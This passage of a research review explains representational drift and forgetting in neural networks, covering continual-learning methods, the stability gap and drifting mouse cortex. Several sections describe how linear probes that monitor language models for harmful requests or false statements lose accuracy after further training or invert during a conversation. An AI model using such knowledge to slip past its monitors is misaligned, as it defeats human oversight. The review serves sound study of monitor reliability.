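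Researchers trained an autoencoder on an image classifier's hidden activity just after the classifier had learned a task, then froze the autoencoder. Later they ran the classifier's new activity for the same task through it. If a concept was no longer active, they fitted a linear map from the new activity back to the old and checked whether the concept returned. They also trained a small classifier to predict each missing concept directly from the new activity. They counted a concept as lost only if the map did not bring it back and the small classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, was exactly zero.

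The study found no lost concepts, but this criterion is very lenient because a classifier that detects a concept correctly even once has an F1 score above zero. The comparison between training methods is more informative. In the simplest experiment, the network learned five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five.

| Training method | Old task, before | Old task, after | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
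| Plain gradient descent | 93.3% | 66.9% | 96.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, which anchors weights | 72.3% | 46.1% | 89.0% |
| Dark Experience Replay++, which replays old examples | 93.4% | 85.6% | 96.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting, which preserves old outputs on new images | 91.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |

Weight anchoring and plain gradient descent both lost about 26 percentage points of accuracy on the old task, but the concepts that seemed to vanish under weight anchoring were much easier to predict from the new activity. Replay preserved accuracy on the old task fairly well, but the concepts that seemed to vanish under it were harder to predict. Accuracy on the old task is therefore a poor guide to how well a method preserves the structure behind the answers.

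Over a sequence of ten tasks, the linear map kept recovering nearly all the old-task accuracy under Learning without Forgetting. Under plain gradient descent, weight anchoring or replay, it recovered less as the network learned more tasks. Some of the information that the map can recover after one new task may therefore be lost after several.

### Features that fade

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, offer an account of how hidden information becomes lost. They treat each feature as an arrow in the hidden space, whose length is the strength of the feature's signal. Further training can rotate the arrow or change its length. Either change can put the feature out of line with its readout, which is repairable. But the feature can also lose "allocated capacity", a measure of how far it has a direction to itself:

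capacity of feature i = (squared length of i)² ÷ sum over all features j, including i, of (dot product of i and j)²

Two features of length 1 at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If one of them rotates until they are 45 degrees apart, both capacities fall to 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. If the rotated feature then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.33 while the other's rises to 0.89.

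The paper treats any such overlap as noise that the readout cannot remove, which is too strict when there are at least as many hidden units as features. In the skewed copying network, two representations 45 degrees apart still allowed a perfect readout, although weight noise harmed it more. When a layer represents more features than it has units, however, a linear readout generally cannot separate them all.

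Masip and colleagues tested their account on a small model that represented 80 features in 20 hidden units and learned five tasks in turn. When the tasks used separate features, the model forgot almost nothing. When all the tasks used the same features, forgetting depended on what the features meant in each task. Performance on old tasks fell by 33% if the features had opposite meanings in different tasks, and by 36% if the old features stayed active but were irrelevant to the new task.

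A fixed readout can fail because the features it depends on have become stronger. Even when the features meant the same thing in every task, performance on the old tasks fell by 21% with the old readout, but hardly at all with a newly trained one. Repeated training had lengthened the feature vectors by more than 40%, so the old readout, which was fitted to shorter vectors, produced outputs that were too large. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) stayed high because it ignores overall scale.

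The researchers also studied a small vision transformer, another type of image network, as it learned five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one shared set of features for several versions of a network. For each old task, they built a readout from the features' current directions, weighted by how important each feature had originally been. This readout should have restored the old accuracy if misalignment were the main problem, but it did so only for the first task, which shared features with the second. The important features had grown weaker, so the researchers attribute most of the loss to fading.

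This seems to contradict *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, but the two tests are different. Anthes and colleagues trained new readouts on old images, so the readouts could amplify weak signals and use any feature that helped. This makes their test better evidence about whether information survives. Masip and colleagues assembled their readout from estimated directions, and its failure does not prove that a trained readout would also fail. Their result, which they call preliminary, does suggest that surviving information can be weak.

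### How much old data the readout needs

If features survive better than readouts, they should need less protection. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) tested this in *Heads collapse, features stay* by training several image networks on sequences of ten tasks and varying how many old examples each network stored for replay. They call a drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting, and a drop in the accuracy of a newly trained linear readout deep forgetting.

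Replaying a small store of old data prevented most deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting fell much more slowly as the store grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the networks replayed nearly all the old data. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting even with minimal replay. Giving each task its own readout made the gap much smaller, but separate readouts did not prevent misalignment in Anthes and colleagues' network, which used no replay.

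The paper attributes the durability of the features to where the gradient acts. Late in training, the readout's weights line up with the average representations of the current classes, and the gradient changes the representation only within the few directions these averages span. Soon after a new task begins without replay, the averages of the old classes have almost no component in those directions. The network then treats old classes much like classes it has never seen.

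Any remaining separation between the old classes lies in other directions, which the gradient doesn't affect. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training, gradually removes it. According to the paper's theorem, each step multiplies the old class averages by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With the values used for one of the paper's CIFAR-100 networks, 0.1 and 0.0001, the averages would take about 69,000 steps to halve. Replay keeps part of the old signal in the directions where the gradient acts. Under the paper's model of replay, any store of old examples, however small, stops the separation from vanishing.

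The readout needs more old data because a few examples are not enough to determine its weights. Suppose the store holds one example of class A, with hidden activity (1, 0), and one of class B, with (−1, 0). Readouts with weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) both classify these two examples correctly, so the stored data give no basis for choosing between them. But another image of class A, with activity (0.8, −0.5), scores 0.8 with the first readout and −0.7 with the second, so only the first classifies it correctly.

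Long training makes this worse. It squeezes the stored examples of each class almost to a single point, while images that were not stored stay spread out. It also pushes the averages of the stored examples too far outward. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest correcting these distortions directly instead of storing more examples, but leave that to later work.

### Probes on a changing model

A probe is a readout trained separately from the model it reads. Researchers train probes on the activity of language models to detect things such as harmful requests or false statements. The model receives no error signal from the probe, so nothing in ordinary training keeps its representations aligned with the probe.

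Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 steps when the model continued training. The information was still there, and fitting an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) between the old and new activity for the same inputs restored the probes in all nine cases without any labels. Rotation alone undid about half of the change.

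Other probes still work after the representation has changed considerably. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect unsafe prompts in four language models, then applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The reasoning models were made by training the originals on reasoning written by a stronger model. In the derived models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

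Tsatsos measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. On the main set of prompts, AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The cosine rule makes this less surprising, since even a 35-degree rotation leaves 82% of the original gap. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation. A probe responds only to movement along its own direction, so the total movement does not reliably show whether the probe still works.

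However, AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would miss the failure at 60 degrees in the rotation example, where the order is right but the threshold is wrong. A probe that transfers well also keeps its existing faults. On a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

### A direction that inverts during a conversation

A language model can represent the same question differently depending on the text that precedes it, even when the model's weights do not change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They looked for a direction in the model's hidden activity that separates factual answers from non-factual ones, and followed that direction through conversations.

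The researchers wrote two kinds of yes/no questions, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. Generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and facts about the model itself. Topic questions covered the subject of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The researchers gave the model each question with "yes" filled in as the answer, then with "no", and recorded its activity as it processed the answer. This let them see how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have chosen.

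On 90% of the generic questions, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether an answer was factual. The regression gives each answer a score, positive for factual and negative for non-factual. The margin summarizes a set of questions:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the other answer scores −2, the question contributes a margin of 5. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the margin becomes −3. The negative margin means that the other answer now scores higher than the factual one. An equal drop in both scores could not cause this, because it would leave the margin unchanged.

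Lampinen and colleagues found that a regression trained only on questions without a conversation failed an easy test, in which they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The regression's margin then became negative on generic questions left out of its training data. The regression's direction may have tracked the expected answer, which in ordinary use is usually the true one. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, to find a direction that marked factual answers in both settings.

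They then tested this sturdier direction on two conversations written in advance. In one, an AI system discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for the generic questions but became negative for the topic questions. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
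|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not listed |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not listed | 0% |

Gemma had not written either conversation, but the results were similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. When they extended the chakras conversation with a final exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers, the margin recovered substantially but remained negative.

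Stories changed the representations much less than the conversations did. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilization inside the sun, they barely changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations follow the role the model is playing and can change even if its knowledge doesn't. The rapid swings in the argument fit this interpretation, but the researchers tested few conversations and did not find the mechanism. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion version changed little.

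Playing a role does not always invert such a direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. With a detailed prompt, the model always identified itself as the character. But a truth probe still scored the false beliefs of the character's era close to other false statements, only slightly nearer to true. The results may differ because these prompts described a character, whereas in the chakras conversation the model appeared to have made the false claims itself. The models and measurements also differed. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes another possibility, that models represent truth along several directions, some general and some specific to a subject. A probe trained on general facts might then miss what happens on one topic.

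Some kinds of training moved the truth direction much further than prompts did. Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to stay in character, using a method that includes written principles and self-descriptions. The cosine between the old and new truth directions averaged 0.40, an angle of about 66 degrees. The original probe still detected that the character's false beliefs had moved toward true, but it missed a shift of modern facts toward false, which a retrained probe detected.

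Steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activity to change its behavior, also depends on fixed directions. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activity just before an answer that predicted whether the answer should be "yes". Adding it with no earlier conversation made the model say "yes" more often, as intended. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made the model say "no" more often. After the consciousness conversation, it still worked roughly as intended, so success in one long conversation did not guarantee success in another.

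### Whether unreadable information is forgotten

For its users, a network that misclassifies every old photograph has forgotten the old task, even if a new readout could still extract the information it needs. Filus and colleagues accept that when a network's readout is linear, losing linear access to information can amount to forgetting.

The usual reply is that hidden information is easy to recover, whereas lost information has to be learned again. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) attributes some sudden drops in performance to a loss of "task alignment" rather than a loss of the underlying knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites evidence that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can restore abilities that appeared lost.

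How easy it is to recover a readout depends on what has been kept from before the change. Anthes and colleagues trained their diagnostic readouts on labeled old images, which a continual learner often lacks. Lanzillotta and colleagues' results show that a small store of old images may preserve the features but still be too small to train a good readout. Dingeto's map requires no labels, but it requires the old model or a record of its activity. After the chakras conversation, simply reversing the probe's sign would not work, because it would fix the topic questions and break the generic ones.

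A small repair can also help on some inputs and hurt on others. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. Probes could detect almost perfectly whether statements containing a negation were true, but several of the original models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training largely fixed that. However, it made the models' answers worse on average when they judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, although probes could still separate the two kinds of text. In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages.

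The objection is therefore right about performance at a given moment, but the reply correctly identifies what would restore it. Information about an old task that the readout can no longer use counts as remembered only if the system has some practical way to recover it.

Stability matters most when the readout cannot change. A network can reorganize its hidden layer without harm if its readout changes to match, or if the changes avoid the directions that the readout uses. An old readout that receives no more training is as fixed as an outside probe, even though it is part of the network. In the conversations Lampinen and colleagues studied, the model's answers changed along with its representations, so there was no clear sign that its later layers were misinterpreting them. But a person relying on the probe would be misled, because a score that meant "factual" at the start of the conversation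 could mean the opposite by the end.

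## Image classifiers that keep or change an old representation while learning new tasks

Training can keep a network's old readouts working in two broad ways as the network learns new tasks. It can hold the weights near their old values, or it can let them change and keep correcting the network's answers on old tasks. Both methods aim for high accuracy on old tasks, but the first should largely preserve the old representation, while the second should allow it to change.

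### Loss functions that protect old tasks

Gradient descent reduces the loss, which is normally just the error on the current examples. Most protective methods change what the loss contains.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring:

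loss = error on the new task + (λ/2) × sum over weights of F × (weight − old weight)²

The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Each weight has its own F, which sets the stiffness of its spring. F comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix and measures how sharply the old task's error rises when that weight moves. The trainer computes F once, when the old task ends, and can then discard the old data.

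The earlier two-weight model shows what F contributes. It starts with weights (1, 0) and has to learn to output 0 for the input (1, 1) while still outputting 1 for (1, 0). If the error is half the squared difference between output and target, F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The second weight can therefore move freely, and training ends at (1, −1), which gives the correct output for both inputs. With equally stiff springs on both weights and a λ of 2, training ends at (0.75, −0.25). The output for (1, 0) drops to 0.75, and the output for (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.5, only halfway to its target.

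EWC does so well here because the old input used only one weight. Suppose the model had first learned to output 1 for (1, 1), with weights (0.5, 0.5), and now had to output 0 for (1, 0). The weights (0, 1) would give both correct outputs, since their sum is still 1. But F is now 1 for both weights, and EWC penalizes each weight's change separately, even when the changes cancel. With a λ of 1, training stops at (0.25, 0.5), where both outputs are wrong by 0.25.

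Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar contrast in a deep network that learned several versions of the MNIST digits, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. When every weight was held equally stiffly, the network kept much of the first task but could not learn the second properly. With EWC it did both, and its error grew only modestly as it learned more tasks. Comparing F between tasks suggested that they shared part of the network. Even when the shuffling covered nearly the whole image, the tasks relied on different weights in the early layers but shared weights near the output.

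EWC also helped an agent learn ten Atari games in rotation. Each game was worth at most 1 point, awarded for playing at human level or better. The agent's total stayed below 1 with plain gradient descent, but it learned several games with EWC. Anchoring was not solely responsible, because the agent also had a few weights reserved for each game and a short-term store of recent play. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) later replicated EWC on digit images in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They again found much less forgetting than with unprotected training, though EWC slightly hindered learning new tasks.

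The method in *Learning without Forgetting* (2016), or LwF, constrains the network's outputs instead of its weights. Before training on a new task, the trainer runs the new images through the old network and records its scores for the old classes. The loss then penalizes departures from those scores:

loss = error on the new task + λ × distance between old and new outputs, measured on the new images

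To measure that distance, the trainer usually converts the scores into probabilities and softens them, so that small differences between unlikely classes still count. Scores of 4 and 0 give probabilities of 98% and 2%, but halving both scores first gives 88% and 12%. The exact distance measure turned out not to matter much. A larger λ favors the old tasks over the new one.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs no old images, but it penalizes changes to the old task's outputs only on images from the new task, so the outputs for old images can still change. For example, in a linear model with two weights, preserving the output for (1, 1) fixes the sum of the weights. The output for (1, 0) depends only on the first weight, which can change if the second weight offsets it.

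Replay deals with this by keeping some of the old examples and their correct answers:

loss = average error over new examples and stored old examples

This loss does not depend on the old weights or hidden activity, so the network can reorganize completely as long as it still gets the stored examples right.

### Twenty image tasks in a row

Van der Veldt and colleagues predicted that weight anchoring would suppress representational drift and that replay would allow it. Si and Qin (2026) tested this prediction in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, using ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. The network learned 100 classes of ImageNet photographs in 20 tasks of five classes each. For replay, Si and Qin stored 300 images per class.

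After every task, they showed the network the same held-out images from the first task and recorded its activity at four depths, called stages. They then calculated the cosine between the network's activity for each image at one checkpoint and at another. ResNet-18 normally rescales its activity using running averages over past training images, which would shift with each new task and could create false drift, so they replaced this step with one that treats each image separately. They trained ten networks for each condition.

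| Training method | What the loss protects | Old tasks | New tasks | Activity for first-task images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Nothing | Rapidly lost | Learned | Any change counts as forgetting, not drift |
| EWC | Important weights | Kept | Learned poorly | Almost frozen |
| LwF | Old outputs on new images | Kept better than without protection | Learned | Changed gradually |
| Replay | Answers to stored old images | Kept best | Learned | Changed steadily at every stage |

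Replay best preserved performance on old tasks, even though the representations of those tasks changed. The similarity between two checkpoints' representations fell smoothly as the number of tasks between them grew, while accuracy on the first task stayed high.

The frozen network is weaker evidence because Si and Qin used a very strong EWC penalty (λ = 500,000). Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network learned new tasks well under EWC, so the poor learning here reflects the strength of this penalty rather than weight anchoring in general. Si and Qin treat EWC as an extreme reference point rather than a fair competitor to replay.

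Much of the drift under replay left the geometry fairly intact. In the three deeper stages, CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 between neighboring checkpoints and about 0.68 to 0.80 between the first checkpoint and the last, 19 tasks later. The network's responses to individual images changed far more over those 19 tasks. A pure rotation would have left CKA at 1, so the geometry also changed, but more slowly than these responses.

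The results for the first stage are harder to interpret. Activity there changed less than in later stages when compared image by image using the cosine, yet CKA was only about 0.64 even between neighboring checkpoints and varied widely between networks. The measures may differ because CKA subtracts each unit's average activity and the cosine does not. If all images produce similar activity in an early stage, that shared activity can keep the cosine high even as the small differences between images change.

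### Eighteen tasks in a recurrent network

Si and Qin ran a second experiment on a recurrent network with 256 hidden units, whose activity changes during a trial. The 18 tasks resembled those neuroscientists give to animals. In each trial the network had to hold a fixation signal, take in one or more stimuli, sometimes wait, and then respond with a direction. Some tasks required a response toward the stimulus ("Go") and others away from it ("Anti"). An input signal identified the current task.

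Without protection, learning each new task largely overwrote the earlier ones, and accuracy on most of those earlier tasks fell to near chance. With 300 stored trials per task, accuracy was 0.95 or higher for nearly every combination of task and checkpoint. The few exceptions included Go tasks tested just after Anti tasks were introduced.

The hidden activity changed greatly over the same period. Si and Qin measured this change in several ways, each time correlating activity on the same trials at two checkpoints. The figures below compare the first checkpoint with the last, 17 tasks later.

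| Activity compared, under replay | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Each unit's average over the trial, across all units | about 0.63 |
| All units at all moments of the trial | 0.59 |
| Each unit's course over time | about 0.43 |

The units thus kept their average activity better than their timing. Many became active at different moments, though the network performed the task as well as before. The organization of the trial was also preserved, in that activity during the response at one checkpoint still resembled activity during the response at a distant one. In the unprotected networks, such distant states were almost uncorrelated.

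EWC and LwF did not work reliably enough in the recurrent network for a useful comparison, so the ranking of methods comes only from the image classifier. The evidence that replay allows drift comes from both networks, which are of quite different kinds.

### Anchoring the representation itself

The comparison between methods can't show whether holding a representation still makes new learning harder, because EWC and replay differ in many ways, including how far they let the weights move and how well they preserve old answers. For a cleaner test, Si and Qin trained with replay throughout and added a single penalty of adjustable strength.

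After the first task, they stored the image network's activity for a fixed set of first-task images at its two deepest stages. During all later tasks, the loss was

loss = replay loss + strength × average of (squared distance between current and stored activity ÷ average squared length of stored activity)

They measured how well the network learned new tasks by "forward accuracy", the network's best validation accuracy on each new task while training on it, averaged over the tasks. As they strengthened the anchor, the first task's representation moved less and accuracy on that task held steady, but forward accuracy fell.

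This is the study's most direct evidence on whether performance on an old task depends on a stable representation. When replay was already preserving the network's old answers, also holding the representation still didn't improve performance on the old task, and it made the network worse at learning new ones. With 300 stored images per class, replay may have left little room for improvement on the old task, so holding the representation still might help a network that has only a few stored images.

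The penalty is also stricter than a readout requires. If the activity for every old image rotated by 60 degrees without changing length, the distance term would be 1, the same as if all that activity had dropped to zero. A new readout could fully correct a rotation of the whole space, but it could recover nothing from zero activity. The experiment therefore shows a downside of fixing the activity of individual units, but doesn't measure the downside of fixing only the geometry. Si and Qin accept that some other anchor might suppress drift with less of a downside.

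The experiment also does not prove that drift is useful. Drift might help a network stay adaptable, or it might be an unavoidable side effect of the weight changes that new tasks require. The anchor blocks both drift and those weight changes, so the harm it does fits either explanation. Telling them apart would require comparing networks that differ in drift but match in old accuracy, new accuracy and how far their weights moved, which Si and Qin did not do. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that a moderate amount of forgetting made networks learn more efficiently, even on data that did not change over time. However, that finding concerns information a network discards, and under replay a representation can drift without the network losing the old task.

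The protocol was also fairly easy. At test time, the network received each image's task label and had to choose among only five classes. If it had to choose among all 100, the representations of different tasks would also have to stay distinct, and the pattern of drift might differ. The researchers did not vary the order of the tasks.

### Depth and width

The same training method can produce different trade-offs in networks of different shapes. *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of ResNet-18 with nearly the same number of weights, so a network with fewer layers could have more channels, or parallel feature maps, in each layer. All versions learned 100 ImageNet classes in ten tasks using iCaRL, a method that stores 2,000 old images and penalizes changes to old outputs. The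 test images had no labels identifying which task they came from.

"Forgetting" in the table is the average drop, in percentage points, from an old task's best accuracy to its final accuracy. The figures are averages over five task orders, with standard deviations.

| Network | Accuracy on new tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, 64 initial channels | 86.4 ± 0.6% | 35.8 ± 1.6 |
| 10 layers, 96 initial channels | 83.4 ± 0.8% | 33.2 ± 1.3 |
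| 18 layers, 64 initial channels, wider input to the readout | 84.6 ± 0.4% | 34.2 ± 2.0 |
| 26 layers, 52 initial channels | 86.7 ± 0.7% | 36.0 ± 1.8 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that deeper networks are more plastic and wider ones more stable. Making the network shallower clearly lowered accuracy on new tasks, by three points, which is several times the variation between runs. The gain in stability is less certain, and the 26-layer network barely differed from the original on either measure.

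The wide networks may also have forgotten less partly because they had learned less to begin with. Subtracting forgetting from new-task accuracy gives a rough estimate of each network's final accuracy on old tasks, which is between 50% and 51% for all four. When Lu and colleagues expressed forgetting as a share of each task's best accuracy, the 10-layer network's advantage over the original shrank to 1.9 points, slightly less than either network's standard deviation.

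Dual-Arch uses separate networks for learning new tasks and retaining old ones. A deep, thin network learns each new task without any constraint to prevent forgetting. A wide, shallow network then learns the task from the correct labels and the first network's outputs, using an ordinary continual-learning method to preserve what it learned earlier. This improved several existing methods while using up to 87% fewer weights. The second network can change slowly because it doesn't have to discover the new features by itself.

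### When tasks conflict

How much a network forgets also depends on what it learns next. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, developed a theory that predicts forgetting from measurable relations between tasks. Their networks minimize the error on the new task plus a penalty for changing the weights, which is equally strong for every weight. In the limit of a very strong penalty, the network makes the smallest weight change that fits the new data perfectly.

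For very wide networks with one readout shared by all tasks, a simplified version of the theory gives the error on the first task, after the network has learned the second, as

forgetting = 2 × (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity)

Relevant-feature similarity measures how much the tasks rely on the same hidden features. Rule similarity measures how similarly they use those shared features. The researchers call the difference between the two measures the conflict between the tasks.

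The formula is easy to check when each task has one example with a target of 1 or −1, and both examples have hidden activity of length 1. If c is the cosine between the two activity patterns, relevant-feature similarity is (c² + c⁴)/2, and rule similarity is c³ when the targets match or −c³ when they are opposite.

| Cosine between the examples | Targets | Relevant-feature similarity | Rule similarity | Forgetting |
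|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Same | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | Opposite | 0.16 | −0.13 | 0.56 |
| 1 | Same | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Opposite | 1 | −1 | 4 |

In the last row, the network has to give the opposite answer to the same input, so its answer moves from 1 to −1, a squared error of 4 on the old task. Forgetting is zero when the tasks share no features or are identical, and greatest when they require opposite answers from the same features.

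Shan and colleagues tested the formula on tasks built from CIFAR-100 images, varying how many images two tasks shared, how many of the shared images mattered for the answers and how many had reversed labels. Conflict predicted forgetting accurately, but the overall similarity of the inputs did not predict it at all. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* reports that when a new task resembles an old one, a network tends to adapt its existing representation, which speeds up learning but worsens performance on the old task. For dissimilar tasks it forms new representations, which is slower but causes less interference.

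Low conflict between each pair of tasks does not guarantee low forgetting over a long sequence. When the tasks were similar, forgetting of the first task rose quickly and then leveled off. When they were dissimilar, forgetting built up over many more tasks and could end up higher.

In this theory, deeper networks forgot less after one new task. Depth also slowed the build-up of forgetting but did not consistently lower its final level. The first result seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, but they kept the total number of weights fixed, so their deeper networks were also narrower, while Shan and colleagues assumed a very large width at every depth. The two studies also used different networks and training methods.

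### Perfect memory and failed learning

The theory of Shan and colleagues gives a stranger result when two tasks share a network's single hidden layer but have separate readouts. With a very strong penalty on changing the hidden weights, as before, the result depends on the load, which is the number of training examples per task divided by the number of hidden units.

When the load is below 1, the new readout has enough weights to fit the new examples on its own, so the hidden layer stays fixed and the network keeps its performance on the old task. Performance on unseen examples of the new task is usually reasonable but worsens rapidly as the load approaches 1.

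Above a load of 1, the hidden layer has to change. At first it changes only in directions that do not affect the old readout, so the network forgets nothing. It fits every training example of the new task, but its error on fresh examples grows without limit. The hidden layer has changed too little to learn the new task's structure, and the readout compensates with enormous weights. The researchers call this catastrophic anterograde interference, meaning that old learning ruins performance on the new task.

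Beyond a critical load, the behavior switches abruptly. The hidden layer now changes in ways that affect the old readout, the network forgets part of the first task, and it can generalize on the second. The critical load is

critical load = 1 ÷ (task similarity)²

Task similarity here is a score that is 1 for identical tasks and close to 0 for unrelated ones. One pair of shuffled-digit tasks scored 0.56, which puts the critical load at about 3.2, so a network with 1,000 hidden units would need more than 3,200 examples per task to avoid the failure. For a more similar pair, which scored 0.81, about 1,500 would be enough. If the score is zero or negative, no amount of data is enough while the penalty stays this strong.

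Anthes, Thorat and colleagues had also confined hidden-layer changes to directions that do not affect the old readout, and their network still learned its second set of digits well. This confinement therefore need not prevent new learning. In Shan and colleagues' theory, the problem comes from making the smallest possible change, even where a larger one would not harm the old task.

For two pairs of unrelated digit tasks at a load of 3, Shan and colleagues found that weakening the penalty to an intermediate strength let the network perform nearly as well on each task as if it had learned that task alone. At that strength, examples from both tasks clustered by class in the hidden layer, whereas with a very strong penalty only the old task's examples did. These results fit Si and Qin's anchoring experiment, in which a tightly held representation preserved the old task but hindered the new ones,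 though Si and Qin anchored activity rather than weights.

The theory doesn't cover the way EWC penalizes changes to some weights more than others, and for long sequences of tasks it assumes that every pair is related in the same way. But the three kinds of behavior also appeared in networks trained by gradient descent, and in sequences of more than two tasks.

### The stability gap

Most of these experiments measured accuracy on old tasks only after the network had finished learning a new one, which can miss large temporary drops during training. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) tested networks after every training step and found that accuracy on old tasks fell sharply when a new task began, then partly or fully recovered. The paper named this the stability gap and reported it with replay, with penalties on output changes and with weight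 anchoring.

Accuracy on old tasks can collapse almost completely. In one experiment by De Lange and colleagues, a network with replay learned 100 classes of images in 20 tasks and ended with an average accuracy of 32.9%. But the lowest accuracy each old task had reached since the network learned it averaged only 0.5%, below the 1% expected from guessing. Testing only every 1,000 steps put this average at 3.6% because it missed the deepest drops. The drops were larger when consecutive tasks were less alike.

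More replay does not remove the problem. Hess and colleagues had already seen the dip in an image network that kept all its old data. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) found it in agents that learn from rewards. The agents had to keep a pole balanced, with each state described by four numbers such as position and angle. For each of three tasks, the researchers rotated or reflected these numbers differently and added a label identifying the task. The physics, the rewards and the distances between states stayed the same. The agents kept practicing every earlier task in equal proportion, yet all four learning algorithms showed a sharp drop on old tasks after at least one switch, across 50 runs each.

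Momentum, a feature of many training methods that carries each update into the next, may be part of the cause. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) found that momentum makes the weights overshoot when the task changes, and that clearing it at the switch often shrinks the gap. Momentum left over from the old task can't be the whole explanation, because Pusch and colleagues cleared it at every switch and still saw the drop. The 2025 paper also cites evidence that much of the gap arises in the final classification layer, which would make the gap partly a temporary mismatch between that layer and the representation.

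The route that training takes through the space of weights also affects how much a network forgets. In the lecture *Forgetting in Brains and Machines*, van de Ven (2026) described a straight line between an image network's old weights and its new ones along which the old task is not forgotten, but gradient descent does not follow that line. Pusch and colleagues looked for such a line in their agents. For two of the algorithms, both versions of soft actor-critic, performance on the first task stayed high all along the line even though it had dropped sharply during training. For the other two, performance fell along the line too, so a straight path without forgetting does not always exist.

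Researchers in Groningen and Leuven have taken up the open question of whether people have a stability gap. A Dutch news article, Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026), gives the example of a student of French who starts Spanish but keeps going to French lessons. An ordinary exam at the end of the year would miss a temporary loss of French. Van de Ven therefore outlined an experiment that would train people on one task, then on that task together with a new one, and test them on the old task both soon after the new one begins and at the end.

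## Neural activity that changes in animals whose behaviour does not

Image classifiers trained with replay can keep giving their old answers while their hidden activity drifts. Neuroscientists had seen something similar in mice years earlier. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed individual brain cells for about a month while five mice repeated a task they already knew well.

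Each mouse ran through a virtual T-shaped maze. White walls at the start meant the reward was to the left at the far end, and black walls meant it was to the right. The stretch in between looked the same on every trial. The mice made few mistakes, even in the first trials of each day, so they were probably not forgetting the task overnight and relearning it.

The recordings came from the posterior parietal cortex, which helps convert what an animal sees into what it does. Drift there would be easy to explain if the mice did not need the area for the task, so the researchers used light to suppress its activity in a second group of mice. Accuracy fell from about 85% to just above chance, even when the suppression came weeks after the mice had stopped improving. The suppression may have affected other areas too, but the result is good evidence that the task depends on this one.

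Driscoll and colleagues recorded a fluorescent signal that rises when a cell is active. They matched cells from day to day by their positions and neighbors, then checked the matches by eye. Mistaking a cell for its neighbor would look like drift, so they counted a cell only on days when they could identify it with high confidence.

On any one day, the cells became active one after another as the mouse moved through the maze, and about 29% of the active cells also responded differently on white and black trials. A similar sequence appeared every day, but over several weeks different cells came to produce it. Only about 2% of the cells that responded differently on the two kinds of trial did so on every day the researchers identified them.

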